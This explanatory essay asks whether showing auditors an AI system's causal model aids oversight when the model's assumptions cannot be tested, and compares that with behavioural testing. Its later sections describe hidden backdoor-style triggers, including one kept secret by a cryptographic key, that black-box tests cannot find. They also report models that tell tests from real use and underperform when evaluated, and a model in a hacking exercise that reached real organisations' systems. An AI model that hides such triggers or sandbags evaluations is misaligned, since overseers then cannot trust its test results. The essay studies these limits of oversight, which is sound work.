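# Whether exposing an AI system's causal model helps oversight when its assumptions cannot be tested

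## What a causal model claims and which claims data cannot check

A causal model describes which variables affect which, and can be used to calculate the effects of interventions. Epidemiologists and economists have long used such models to estimate the effects of drugs, training programmes and taxes from records of what happened, and some AI systems now base their decisions on them. A developer who shows the model to an auditor reveals what the system assumes about the world. But the model's conclusions usually rest on assumptions that cannot be checked against the available data. Whether disclosing the model still helps oversight, and how disclosure compares with simply testing the system's behaviour, depends first on the kind of assumptions involved.

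An imaginary hospital system recommends for or against a treatment. Its developer built it from the records of past patients, which list how severe each patient's illness was on admission, whether doctors gave the treatment, and whether the patient recovered. The developer also discloses a causal graph, a causal model drawn as arrows between variables. One arrow runs from severity to treatment, because doctors treat sicker patients more often. Two more run to recovery, one from severity and one from treatment. Below the graph, the developer states that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and recovery.

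Most of what such a graph claims lies in its missing arrows. Wang, Richardson and Robins explain in *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of the main formal approaches, that a missing arrow rules out a direct effect, while an arrow only allows for one, which may be tiny. The sentence under the hospital's graph is a claim about missing arrows, namely that no hidden variable has arrows into both treatment and recovery.

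Severity is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them move together even if neither affects the other. Because the sicker patients get the treatment, a plain comparison of treated with untreated patients would make it look worse than it is. The hospital wants to know the result of an intervention, in which someone sets the treatment from outside, as an experimenter does, instead of observing what the doctors chose. On the graph, an intervention removes the arrow from severity to treatment and leaves the rest alone. The recovery rate if everyone received the treatment is then

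P(recovery | do(treatment)) = Σₛ P(recovery | treatment, severity = s) × P(severity = s)

where "do" marks a value that someone sets from outside. In words: find the recovery rate of treated patients at each level of severity, then average those rates, weighting each level by its share of all patients. The records supply every quantity on the right, provided that each severity group contains some treated patients. Statisticians use the word identification for this property, that the data together with the stated assumptions fix a single answer to a causal question.

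The formula returns a number whether or not the assumptions hold. If doctors also based treatment on how frail a patient looked but did not record it, the number would mix the effect of the treatment with the effect of frailty, and it would not look unusual. Some assumptions do not appear among the arrows. Wang and colleagues mention that an intervention must leave the other mechanisms unchanged, which fails if patients change their habits once they know they are on the drug. One patient's treatment must also not affect another patient's outcome, an assumption that fails for vaccines.

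### Two models that fit the same records

Setting severity aside for now, we write X for treatment and Y for recovery, each 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of the patients receive the treatment.

In model A, X causes Y and there is no confounder. Patients recover with probability 0.68 if treated and 0.32 if not.

In model B the treatment has no effect on recovery. Half of the patients have a hidden trait U, such as a robust constitution. A patient with U = 1 receives the treatment with probability 0.8 and, independently, recovers with probability 0.8. For a patient with U = 0, both probabilities are 0.2. The share of patients who are treated and recover is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32 from the group with U = 1 plus 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.02 from the group with U = 0, which makes 0.34. Model A gives 0.5 × 0.68, which is also 0.34. The two models also match on the other combinations of treatment and recovery.

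| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Treated and recovered | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Treated, not recovered | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Untreated, not recovered | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Recovery rate if everyone were treated | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Recovery rate if no one were treated | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Effect of the treatment | 0.36 | 0 |

Treating a thousand patients instead of none brings 360 extra recoveries under model A and no extra recoveries under model B. A million more records would not settle which model is right, because they would only give more precise estimates of the same four proportions. The models differ on whether anything unrecorded drives both treatment and recovery. With these records, the claim that nothing does is an untestable assumption, meaning that the available data could not contradict it even if it were false and the data were unlimited.

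A hidden common cause can also make a harmful treatment look beneficial. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical population in which a quarter of the people have a natural resistance to a disease. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the rest. Only resistant patients show a certain symptom, and doctors mostly prescribe the drug to patients who show it. Among the treated, 74% survive, compared with 32% of the untreated. Yet 25% would survive if everyone took the drug, and 40% would survive if no one did. The doctors choose their patients well, but a system that recommended the drug to everyone because of the survival rate among the treated would cause deaths. An analyst could correct for the symptom if it were in the records, but would otherwise have no warning of the problem.

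However, recording another variable does not always make the assumptions testable. *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (Pearl, 2019) describes a procedure that takes in a graph, a question and a dataset, and returns an estimate and a "fit index", which measures how compatible the data are with the graph. The paper's example has three variables, which are taking a drug, recovery, and gender, and gender affects the other two. The procedure returns an estimate, but the fit index is null because the graph's assumptions have no implications that the data could test.

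The reason is that every pair of variables in the graph is joined by an arrow. Data can count against a graph that omits an arrow between two recorded variables, because the omission usually implies that the two are statistically independent, perhaps once some third variable is held fixed. This independence is a testable implication, and its absence from the data counts against the model. If the hospital's developer had left out the arrow from severity to treatment, a correlation between the two would have been evidence against the graph. When all three pairs are joined, any table of frequencies fits. The graph still makes strong assumptions, including that recovery does not influence who takes the drug and that gender is the only common cause, but the data can neither refute nor support them. The hospital's graph has the same shape, with severity in place of gender, so its fit index would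 also be null. Pearl still favours writing such assumptions down so that people can judge how plausible they are.

### Why better data of the same kind do not help

Pearl sorts questions about cause and effect into three levels. The first is association, such as how often treated patients recover. The second is intervention, such as how often patients would recover if the hospital treated everyone. The third and highest level is counterfactual, about what would have happened to someone had things gone differently, such as whether a patient who took the drug and died would have lived without it.

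In their causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues proved that for almost every causal model, even complete information at one level leaves some questions at a higher level unanswered. "Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution over models has zero probability of being an exception. Between association and intervention, the result holds for every model. Whatever the true model, some rival agrees with it on every observation but disagrees about an intervention. When the variables are correlated, the proof builds this rival by making them all depend on a single hidden cause, which is how Model B is built.

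Causal inference is still possible under the theorem. Observations combined with a causal graph often determine the effect of an intervention, as in the hospital's formula, but the graph has to supply whatever the observations cannot.

*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves that any assumption strong enough to license inferences from experiments to counterfactuals in general is statistically unverifiable, even when the order in time of all the variables is known. Data therefore cannot show that a particular case is one of the rare exceptions where experiments settle the counterfactuals.

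### Three grades of untestable assumption

"Untestable" always means untestable with some particular stock of evidence, and it matters a good deal to an auditor which stock that is.

The least serious case is an assumption that the present data cannot check but obtainable data could. If the concern is frailty, the hospital can start recording it. The hospital can also run a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the treatment, so that no trait of the patient can influence the choice. If the formula applied to the old records gave an effect of 0.36 and a trial on similar patients found no effect, at least one of the developer's assumptions would have to be rejected. Agreement between the two results would be weaker evidence for the assumptions, since the effects of two hidden causes can cancel out. In such cases, an auditor can ask for the missing data.

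Other assumptions could be tested only by an experiment that nobody can or should run. For example, no ethics board would let a hospital randomly withhold an established emergency treatment from dying patients. The assumption may be worded exactly as before (nothing unrecorded affects both treatment and recovery), so its grade depends on the circumstances, not the wording. It still has a definite meaning, because we know what trial result would refute it. Experts can therefore argue about what the trial would have shown, using evidence from similar cases.

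Some causal models include assumptions that no experiment can check, because they relate what happens to a person in one possible world to what happens to the same person in another. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2012) explains that nobody can run an experiment in which the same person both gets the treatment and does not.

Suppose the hospital did run a perfect trial, and 68% of the treated and 32% of the untreated recovered. These results fit a treatment that saves 36 patients in every hundred and harms nobody. They fit equally well a treatment that saves 68 and harms the other 32, who would have recovered if left alone. The average effect is the same, but most people would think the two treatments very different. Choosing the first reading requires assuming monotonicity, meaning that the treatment never prevents a recovery that would have happened without it.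 *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026), which aims to choose the experiments that would most narrow an uncertain causal estimate, lists several candidate pieces of evidence and labels each as a realizable trial or an assumption. The only entry labeled an assumption is the share of patients that this "no harm" condition concerns.

Developers can make assumptions of this sort without noticing. People often write a causal model as a set of equations, one for each variable, each with its own random error term, and assume that the errors are independent. This assumption looks routine to a statistician, but Wang and colleagues counted the constraints it imposes when there are just three yes-or-no variables, such as severity, treatment and recovery. They list the value each variable would take under every setting of its causes, which gives one value for severity,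 two for treatment and four for recovery. A distribution over these seven quantities has 2⁷ − 1 = 127 free parameters. Assuming no unmeasured confounding reduces the number to 123, while assuming independent errors reduces it to 19. None of the further 104 constraints is needed to estimate the average effect of the treatment, and most of them relate different possible worlds, so even a randomised trial could not test them.

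An auditor cannot tell from the drawing alone which of these commitments the developer intends. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) shows that the same graph can serve as a model of observations, of interventions or of counterfactuals, and that each step up supports more conclusions but requires stronger assumptions that are harder to refute. An auditor therefore needs to know which kind of model the developer intends, as well as the arrows. If the hospital's system relies only on average effects, the developer can drop the counterfactual assumptions without losing any conclusion the system needs.

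A randomised trial cannot check every claim a causal model makes about individuals. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, gives the example of a trial of a drug at doses from 0 to 10. One patient, Alice, took a dose of 4 and ended with a health score of 5. The trial shows that raising the dose from 4 to 6 adds about 1.9 points on average. In one model, patients keep their rank, so those who do worse than others on the lower dose also do worse on the higher one. By that model's equations, Alice would have scored about 6.9 on a dose of 6. In another model, the ranks reverse between the two doses, and she would have scored about 12.6. Both models reproduce the trial's results at every dose.

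The statistician Philip Dawid called such statements "metaphysical" in 2000 and wanted causal analysis to stop at interventions. De Lara accepts that a model of Alice's other outcomes rests on an arbitrary choice but would keep such models, because the usual definitions of harm, credit and fairness to an individual depend on them. For an audit, both positions imply that when a system's recommendation depends on what would have happened to a particular patient, it rests partly on someone's choice, which the developer should not present as a finding.

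Recent work has somewhat expanded what experiments can measure. In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) worked out which counterfactual quantities can be sampled directly. For instance, if doctors record what they would have prescribed before a lottery decides the treatment instead, the hospital can learn how the patients they would have treated fare without treatment, which many had thought impossible to measure. In *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026) examined what else can be inferred from such data. Experiments still cannot determine how many patients a treatment saves and how many it harms, because a person can go through a given causal process only once.

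### A model of the world and an account of the system

The graph of severity, treatment and recovery describes the hospital's patients. It belongs to the system's world model, which is its representation of its environment. The developer could also disclose how the software arrives at its recommendations, for instance that it uses age and severity but not the patient's insurer. This is a separate claim, and either can be true while the other is false. The software may follow a graph that is wrong about medicine, or the developer may publish an excellent graph that the software never uses. The two are easy to confuse because both can be drawn as boxes and arrows, but an arrow from treatment to recovery is about patients, while an arrow from blood pressure to the recommendation is about the software.

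Auditors can test a causal claim about an AI tool's decisions much more easily than one about the world the tool observes. *Counterfactual Realizability* describes a tool that issues speeding tickets from traffic footage. Government auditors suspect that it penalises cars of certain colours, so they use ordinary video-editing software to swap the colours at random, leaving each car's speed unchanged. If the rate of tickets changes, colour has a direct effect on the tool's decision. Colour might also have an effect on the road, if other drivers react to a red car in a way that alters its speed. To test that, the auditors would have to recruit drivers and assign them cars at random.

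An auditor who has a copy of the software and can fix its random numbers can run the same case twice, which nobody can do with Alice. In the hospital system, the auditor can submit a patient file, change one entry, submit it again, and compare the two recommendations. The auditor can repeat this for thousands of files in an afternoon and learn in detail what the software responds to. But none of these runs gives a treatment to a patient or withholds one, so the auditor still would not know whether something unrecorded affects both treatment and recovery.

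## What an auditor gains from seeing assumptions that may be false

The hospital's developer assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and recovery. Neither the patient records nor repeated runs of the software can show whether this is true, so it is not obvious what an auditor gains from reading the assumption.

Pearl values what he calls transparency even where data cannot test the assumptions, because readers can still judge whether the assumptions are scientifically plausible and whether to add others. A doctor who reads the hospital's graph may know that her colleagues base decisions on how frail a patient looks, and can object that frailty is missing. She could hardly have noticed the omission from a list of recommendations. Pearl thinks graphs suit such readers because they only have to judge what affects what. Anyone can then work out from the graph which variables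 should be statistically independent.

Other assumptions are hard to judge even when they are disclosed. Economists often model shoppers' choices by adding to the value of each product a random term ε with the distribution function exp(−exp(−ε)). Andrews, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2020) point out in *Transparency in Structural Research* that neither the formula nor its graph, a single hump much like a normal curve, helps a reader decide whether this is reasonable. Its consequences are more informative. The assumption can mean that market shares alone determine where buyers go when a product disappears. If product A has half the market and B and C have a quarter each, the model splits A's former buyers equally between B and C, even if B is nearly a copy of A. An auditor who could not judge the formula can easily object to that result. Auditors can therefore benefit from asking a developer what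 the assumptions imply, as well as what they are.

### How much of the evidence reaches the reader

Andrews and colleagues also propose a way to measure transparency. A researcher has data D and reports an estimate ĉ of some quantity c, such as the effect of a treatment, along with other statistics t̂. A reader sees the report but not the data, and may reject the researcher's assumptions. The reader combines the report with their own beliefs, settles on a figure for c, and suffers a loss equal to the square of the error. The transparency of the report for that reader is

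T = (var(c) − E[var(c | ĉ, t̂)]) / (var(c) − E[var(c | D)])

Under this kind of loss, the reader's best choice is the average of their beliefs about c, and their expected loss is the variance of those beliefs. With no evidence, that loss is var(c). The reader expects it to be E[var(c | ĉ, t̂)] after reading the report, and E[var(c | D)] after analysing the full data under their own assumptions. The numerator of T is the reduction in expected loss from the report, and the denominator is the largest reduction possible from the data. If the expected loss is 10 with no evidence, 4 after the report and 2 after the full data, T is 6/8, or 0.75. When even the full data would not reduce the expected loss, Andrews and colleagues set T to 1.

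Their main example concerns an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts the treatment and, the researcher hopes, has no other route to the outcome. Suppose the hospital wants to know how the dose of a drug affects a recovery score. Some doctors favour higher doses than others, and the duty roster determines which doctor a patient meets. Write Z for the doctor's preference for high doses, X for the dose and Y for the recovery score:

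X = gZ + V

Y = cX + aZ + ε

Here g is the rise in dose when Z goes up by one unit, and c is the effect the hospital wants to know. V is everything else that influences the dose, and ε is everything else that influences the recovery score. Hidden patient traits may affect both V and ε. The coefficient a is any effect the doctor has on recovery other than through the dose. The developer assumes a is zero. This is an exclusion restriction, the assumption that one variable affects an outcome only through another named variable. It fails if the doctors who prefer high doses also order more tests and the tests help patients.

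A one-unit rise in Z raises the recovery score by gc through the dose and by a directly. The usual estimate divides the total, gc + a, by g, so with enough data it converges to c + a/g. Suppose the developer reports an estimate of 2.0, and the auditor believes the extra tests add 0.3 points to the score, so a = 0.3. If the developer also reports that g is 0.5, the auditor can calculate a bias of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and a corrected effect of 1.4. The auditor cannot make this correction without g, because the corrected effect would be 0.5 if g were 0.2, and −1.0 if g were 0.1, which would mean the drug is harmful.

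In this example, the estimate and g together have a transparency of 1 for every reader, whatever the reader believes about a. The two numbers contain everything in the data that is relevant to c, so publishing g alongside the estimate helps the auditor as much as publishing the whole dataset would.

Yet c remains unidentified, because the data only fix g at 0.5 and gc + a at 1.0. They are consistent with an effect of c = 2.0 and no bypass (a = 0), an effect of 1.4 with a = 0.3, or no effect with a = 1.0. Full transparency means only that the auditor has already learned everything the data can show.

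How much the auditor learns depends on how well they know a. If an auditor starts with no firm view about c, and their best guess for a is 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, they can be 95% confident that c lies between about 1.0 and 1.8. With a standard deviation of 1, the range is about −2.5 to 5.3, and the disclosure has hardly helped. T is 1 in both cases, so a high score is not a sign that the system's conclusion is safe.

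Sometimes readers need to know only the direction in which a false assumption would bias a result. *Recent Developments in Econometrics for Transparency and Communication*, a lecture to economists by Andrews, discusses a 2011 study by Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon, who found that African ethnic groups more exposed to the slave trade are less trusting today. One of their methods used a group's distance from the coast as an instrument for its exposure. A critic might object that living near the coast affects trust in other ways, such as by making travel easier. These could explain away the result only if they made coastal people less trusting. Outside Africa, where the slave trade could not be responsible, the link between trust and the coast is weak, and trust is mostly a little higher near the sea. A reader who accepts the comparison would conclude that the effect is real and perhaps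 larger than the published estimate. Both raising and answering the objection require knowing which instrument the study used.

A report that serves readers well can differ from the one that gives the best single answer. Andrews describes an experiment that records how many customers buy at several prices. Suppose 20% buy at the lowest of three prices, 10% at the middle one and 15% at the highest. Everyone agrees that demand does not rise with price, so the analyst could sort the results into 20%, 15% and 10%, which on average brings them closer to the truth. But the unsorted figures suggest that demand is about the same at the two higher prices, and sorting removes that evidence. Andrews and Shapiro proved that in this setting any reporting rule that cannot be improved on for making decisions discards information that readers could have used. A pricing system may therefore be right to act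 on the sorted figures, but its auditor should ask for the unsorted ones.

In *Discussion on "Transparency in Structural Research"* (2020), the econometrician Elie Tamer welcomes the work of Andrews and colleagues and proposes a complementary approach. Tamer objects to treating identification as a yes-or-no matter and argues that researchers should list the assumptions readers are likely to distrust, relax them, and report the range of answers that remains possible. One of Tamer's examples is a model of trade between countries, which assumed that unobserved influences on trade vary by the same amount for every pair of countries. The coefficient on legal systems was 0.358, with a confidence interval from 0.002 to 0.715. When Tamer and two co-authors let the variation depend on distance, the interval ran from −0.242 to −0.009, so the apparent effect changed sign.

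With Tamer's ranges, readers don't have to say how badly an assumption fails, which the hospital's auditor had to do for a. The researcher, though, has to guess which assumptions readers distrust. Economists writing for other economists may guess well, but a developer who wants to pass an audit has a reason to relax the harmless assumptions and keep the doubtful ones. If the developer discloses the whole model, the auditor can choose which assumptions to relax.

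### Fragile results and better research designs

Economists were already arguing about this in the 1980s. Leamer (1983), in *Let's Take the Con out of Econometrics*, complained that researchers fitted perhaps thousands of models and published the one they liked. He compared them to two farmers who notice that crops grow better under trees where birds roost. One credits the droppings, and the other credits the shade based on the same data.

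Leamer divided the uncertainty of an estimate into two parts. Sampling uncertainty shrinks as the data grow, but uncertainty about whether the model is right does not, and the data can't be used to estimate its size. If a roomful of volunteers measures the width of a coin with rulers, recruiting three more roomfuls will halve the standard error, but a micrometer would give a more accurate answer.

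Since the reader has to judge the second kind of uncertainty, Leamer wanted researchers to show how their conclusions depend on their assumptions, a mapping he called "the message." His example used 1950 data from 44 American states to estimate the death penalty's effect on murder. A simple regression implied that each execution prevented about 13 murders, with a standard error of 7. Leamer then imagined five researchers who disagreed about which variables a model of the murder rate must include. Each could drop the other variables or combine them in any proportions, and Leamer calculated the most extreme estimates each could reach.

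| Researcher | Variables the researcher insists on | Change in murders per execution |
|---|---|---|
| Right winger | Punishment | −22.56 to −0.86 |
| Rational maximizer | Punishment and economic conditions | −15.91 to −10.24 |
| Eye-for-an-eye | Probability of execution | −28.66 to 1.91 |
| Bleeding heart | Economic conditions | −25.59 to 12.37 |
| Crime of passion | Economic and social conditions | −17.32 to 4.10 |

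The right winger and the rational maximizer find that executions deter murder whatever they do with the doubtful variables. The other three can find either that executions prevent murders or that they cause them, depending on how they treat those variables. Leamer concluded that any inference from these data was too fragile to believe. A reader who saw only the rational maximizer's results would have thought the finding was solid, because every version of that model gives at least ten fewer murders per execution. The reader has to know which variables the researcher refused to drop in order to discover the fragility.

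Leamer's method drew strong criticism. McAleer, Pagan and Volker (1985), in *What Will Take the Con Out of Econometrics?*, proved that his extreme estimates depend only on a standard statistic for deciding whether to drop variables, and concluded that they add nothing to traditional methods. They also found the method as arbitrary as the selective reporting it was supposed to replace. Ehrlich and Liu (1999), in *Sensitivity analyses of the deterrence hypothesis*, applied Leamer's method to well-known models of demand, production and investment in education, and argued that the results showed it to be a flawed way to judge a model. Isaac Ehrlich had a stake in the matter, having published the best-known evidence for deterrence in the 1970s. But the point about arbitrariness is a good one, because someone who may call any variable doubtful can make most findings look fragile. The criticism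 applies less to the demand that researchers reveal their choices, since McAleer, Pagan and Volker had to know Leamer's choices to call them arbitrary.

In 2010 Joshua Angrist and Jörn-Steffen Pischke gave a different answer in *The Credibility Revolution in Empirical Economics*. They agreed that much of the work Leamer attacked had been poor, but they credited the later improvement mainly to better research design, not to reporting more alternatives. Economists had begun looking for cases in which a lottery, an arbitrary cut-off or some accident decided who received a treatment. The researcher then needs fewer assumptions about the many other influences on the outcome, so the result is less fragile. An auditor who took this advice would spend less time on the hospital's list of variables and more on why some patients received the treatment while similar patients did not.

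A good study design reduces the assumptions needed but doesn't remove them all. Leamer imagined a technician who uses a calculator in the fields to assign fertiliser at random. The calculator overheats in the sun and produces large numbers, which the technician reads as "no fertiliser", so only the shaded plots get fertiliser. An auditor also usually has to learn about the design from the developer, because the same recommendation could come from a trial or a biased comparison.

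A paragraph about research design does not guarantee that the design produced the result. Andrews and colleagues examined 123 articles with explicit economic models, published in four leading journals in 2018 and 2019, and found that 80% discussed identification. Many authors used the word loosely, writing, for instance, that some feature of the data "mainly" identified a quantity. Identification is a property of the model, and the calculation that produces the estimate may not use that feature at all. An auditor should therefore ask which data the reported number depends on, as well as which data could in principle have settled the question.

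### Judging a model by its predictions

Milton Friedman argued in 1953 that economists should not worry whether their assumptions are realistic. An expert billiards player makes shots as if he had solved the equations of motion, so a theory that assumes he solves them will predict his shots well. On this view, an auditor could ignore the hospital's causal graph and check whether the system's predictions come true.

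Friedman's own standard is more demanding. Conjectures and Refutations' *Milton Friedman's Methodology Essay* (2020), a hostile blog post, quotes him as saying that economics should predict "the consequences of any change in circumstances", so success in unchanged circumstances is not enough. Suppose the hospital system predicts that 68% of treated patients will recover. As long as doctors go on choosing patients as before, the prediction will be right every month under both model A and model B above. If this record then persuades the hospital to follow the system's advice and treat everyone, the prediction will fail under model B, where the treatment does nothing, because doctors are no longer choosing which patients to treat.

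Robert Lucas made a similar argument about economic policy in 1976. The large statistical models of the time forecast the economy fairly well over short periods, and governments used them to compare policies. But the relationships in those models reflected how people behaved under the existing policy. If a government tries to exploit an observed link between high inflation and low unemployment, people learn to expect inflation, and the link weakens. Lucas concluded that accurate short-term forecasts were no evidence that a model could evaluate a new policy. The hospital's prediction fails for a simpler reason, since the patients need not change their behaviour, but in both cases the data come from an arrangement that the decision would end.

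Lucas wanted economists to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as what people want and what technology allows. That requires more assumptions about things nobody observes. Under what the econometrician Charles Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility", an inference becomes less believable as its assumptions become stronger. The hospital's randomised trial, for example, only narrowed the number of patients saved to between 36 and 68 in every hundred, and a reader who doubts the "no harm" assumption has no reason to believe the exact figure of 36. Manski advises researchers to begin with the weakest assumptions and show what each further one adds to the conclusion. If a developer discloses only the final number, the auditor cannot go back to the wider, more credible range.

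### Whether people catch more mistakes when they can see the model

All these arguments assume that readers make good use of what they see. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a statistical model. Some saw the model's workings, such as the $350,000 it added for each bathroom and the $1,000 for each square foot, while others saw only its predictions. In the first three experiments, the researchers also varied whether the model used two features of an apartment or eight. Both versions made the same predictions for almost every apartment, so any difference in people's answers came from how the researchers presented the model.

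People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better than the others at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, even though following them would have made their estimates more accurate.

To see whether people would notice a large mistake, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model made no adjustment for the odd layout and added $1,050,000 for the bathrooms alone. The table shows how seeing the model affected people's willingness to depart from the inflated price. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if seeing the model had no effect.

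| Experiment | Participants | What was distinctive | Effect of seeing the model on correcting the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Worse (p = 0.003) |
| 2 | 750 | Prices ten times lower | Worse (p < 0.001) |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimates before they saw the model | No clear difference (p = 0.847) |
| 4, no warning | 397 | No message about the layout | Worse (p < 0.001) |
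| 4, warning | 403 | A message pointed out the odd layout | No clear difference (p = 0.996) |

The researchers think the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The fourth experiment supports this explanation, since a one-line warning removed the disadvantage. The third is harder to interpret. People who first priced the apartment themselves may have noticed its layout, but they also saw their own earlier price when giving a final answer, whereas people in the first two experiments saw their guess of the model's prediction.

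These results count against the claim that disclosure always helps, but they do not apply directly to an audit. The participants were members of the public who spent a few minutes on the task, were paid at most $2.50, and judged one apartment at a time. They saw the weights in a formula for predicting prices, not a set of causal assumptions. They could also see the mistake in the apartment's description, whereas an auditor could not tell from any patient's file that doctors had been basing their decisions on frailty.

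The researchers invented the strange apartment after reading the model's weights and noticing that it would value extra bathrooms highly, no matter how few bedrooms there were. They say this weakness would have been harder to find in a black box. Seeing the weights therefore helped them look for cases where the model would fail, even though it hindered people reviewing single cases.

For decision aids, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest warning users about unusual cases, asking for their own prediction first, and hiding the model's workings until someone requests them. Before opening the hospital's graph, an auditor could similarly ask several doctors why they treat one patient and not another, write down the reasons, and then check which of them the developer left out.

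## What behavioural testing shows and where it stops

An auditor who distrusts the hospital's causal graph can instead use behavioural testing, which evaluates a system by its outputs on chosen inputs. Because the auditor decides what goes into each patient file, each test is an experiment on the system and avoids the confounding that biases comparisons between patients.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a discussion of what access auditors need, lists other advantages: auditors can easily repeat their queries, the method works whatever is inside the software, and the results show how the system would really behave. The paper concludes that every audit should include at least this kind of access, usually called black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system being audited. A causal graph in the developer's documents, by contrast, may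 describe an earlier version of the system.

However, counting failures only works if the auditor can recognise them in the output. If the system recommends penicillin for a patient with a recorded allergy, the auditor can see the mistake. If it recommends a treatment that does nothing, as in model B above, the output looks just like good advice.

### How much a clean run of tests proves

Suppose the system fails on a fraction p of patient files. The auditor draws n files independently at random, and the system handles all of them correctly. The probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find out how high the failure rate could plausibly be, the auditor looks for the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

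(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If n independent tests produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the bound is about 1 in 1,000.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how many random tests are needed to find a rare problem. If the problem affects one input in 1,000, a tester needs 2,996 tests for a 95% chance of finding it and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

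The 95% confidence level describes the testing method. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 1,000, fewer than 5% of auditors who ran 3,000 tests would see no failures. The probability that the hospital's system has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 also depends on what the auditor had reason to expect before testing.

Whether 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how serious the failure is and how many people use the system. If the hospital group treats 100,000 patients a year, a system that passed all 3,000 tests could still fail 100 times a year. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes three million tests without a failure. That may be feasible if a computer can mark the answers, but a doctor who spent a minute on each would need more than 25 working years.

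### Triggers that random tests rarely meet

Now suppose that the system works well except when a patient takes a certain pair of drugs, which happens in one file in 100,000. The chance that 10,000 random tests include at least one such file is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. The auditor will most likely see a perfect record.

| Random tests | Chance of meeting the trigger at least once |
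|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 63% |
| 300,000 | 95% |

A failure that affects one patient in 100,000 may be tolerable. It is more worrying if each failure is disastrous, or if the trigger is much more common in use than in the tests. Srivastava gives the example of a self-driving car that its developer tested on data with very little snow. A customer in a snowy region drives in snow on nearly every trip.

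Srivastava turns this worry into a lower bound on error. A safe system and an unsafe one can produce identical outputs except on trigger inputs, where the unsafe one fails. Unless a test hits the trigger, the auditor sees the same results from both systems and has to give both the same risk estimate, which must be wrong for at least one of them. If the trigger appears in one test in 100,000 but in 20% of real cases, and always makes the unsafe system fail, the true failure rate is 0 for the safe system and 20% for the unsafe one. By Srivastava's formula, any method of estimating that rate from 10,000 random tests has an average error of at least 4.5 percentage points on one of the two systems.

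An auditor can also choose each test based on earlier answers. To show that this may not help, Srivastava scatters the triggers among the inputs in a pattern that looks random, so the auditor can't use earlier answers to work out where to look next. The guaranteed error is much smaller in this case, because the triggers are on average as rare in use as in the tests. To make them rare in the tests but common in use, Srivastava needs a secret cryptographic key. Someone with the key can produce trigger inputs at will, while a tester without it could not find one in any feasible time, assuming that certain standard codes are hard to break.

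These bounds describe worst cases, in which the two systems match exactly away from the trigger and the tester has no idea where the trigger lies. Srivastava says the results do not imply that ordinary trained systems behave like this. Real faults often affect behaviour away from the trigger too. For example, a system that mishandles a pair of drugs may also give slightly odd advice about one of them alone. The bounds also no longer apply if the tester has some outside reason to suspect a particular trigger, such as that pair of drugs or snow.

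### The assumption that deployment resembles the test

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate for files like the ones in the test. To apply that limit to future patients, the auditor must assume that their files will come from the same mix, and that the system will treat a real file as it treats a test file. Neither assumption can be checked before the system goes into use, because until then every result comes from a test file. Behavioural testing therefore relies on untestable assumptions, much as the hospital's formula relies on there being no hidden common cause. The problem is relatively mild here because monitoring the system in use would provide the missing data, though by then any failures would have reached patients.

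The problem is worse when a system can pick up signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that passing a finite set of tests then shows only that the system is one of a class of systems that behave alike when tested. The tests still provide evidence of how the system behaves under test conditions.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, describes an "evaluation gap" between general-purpose AI systems' test results before release and their real-world performance, and traces it to several weaknesses. Many tests do not measure what they are meant to, because models can often use shortcuts to answer multiple-choice questions correctly. Good scores also fail to predict behaviour in use. When researchers trained language models to sound warmer, the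 models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models. Testers also cannot anticipate every way a user might phrase a request, and some safeguards that block a harmful request let it through when the user rewrites it in the past tense.

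Bengio and colleagues also report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, and that in experiments some have underperformed when evaluated. This applies less to the hospital's system, which receives only a standard form and so has few clues that a file is a test, particularly if the auditor copied it from an old record. Changes in the files are a bigger concern, because a hospital that adopts the system may start to admit different patients, or its doctors may fill in the form differently.

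Testers can be wrong about the test itself. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, measures their hacking ability with exercises in which a model has to break into another machine on a fictional network and retrieve a secret. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model had gained access to the real systems of three organisations during three such exercises. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published in September, the instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

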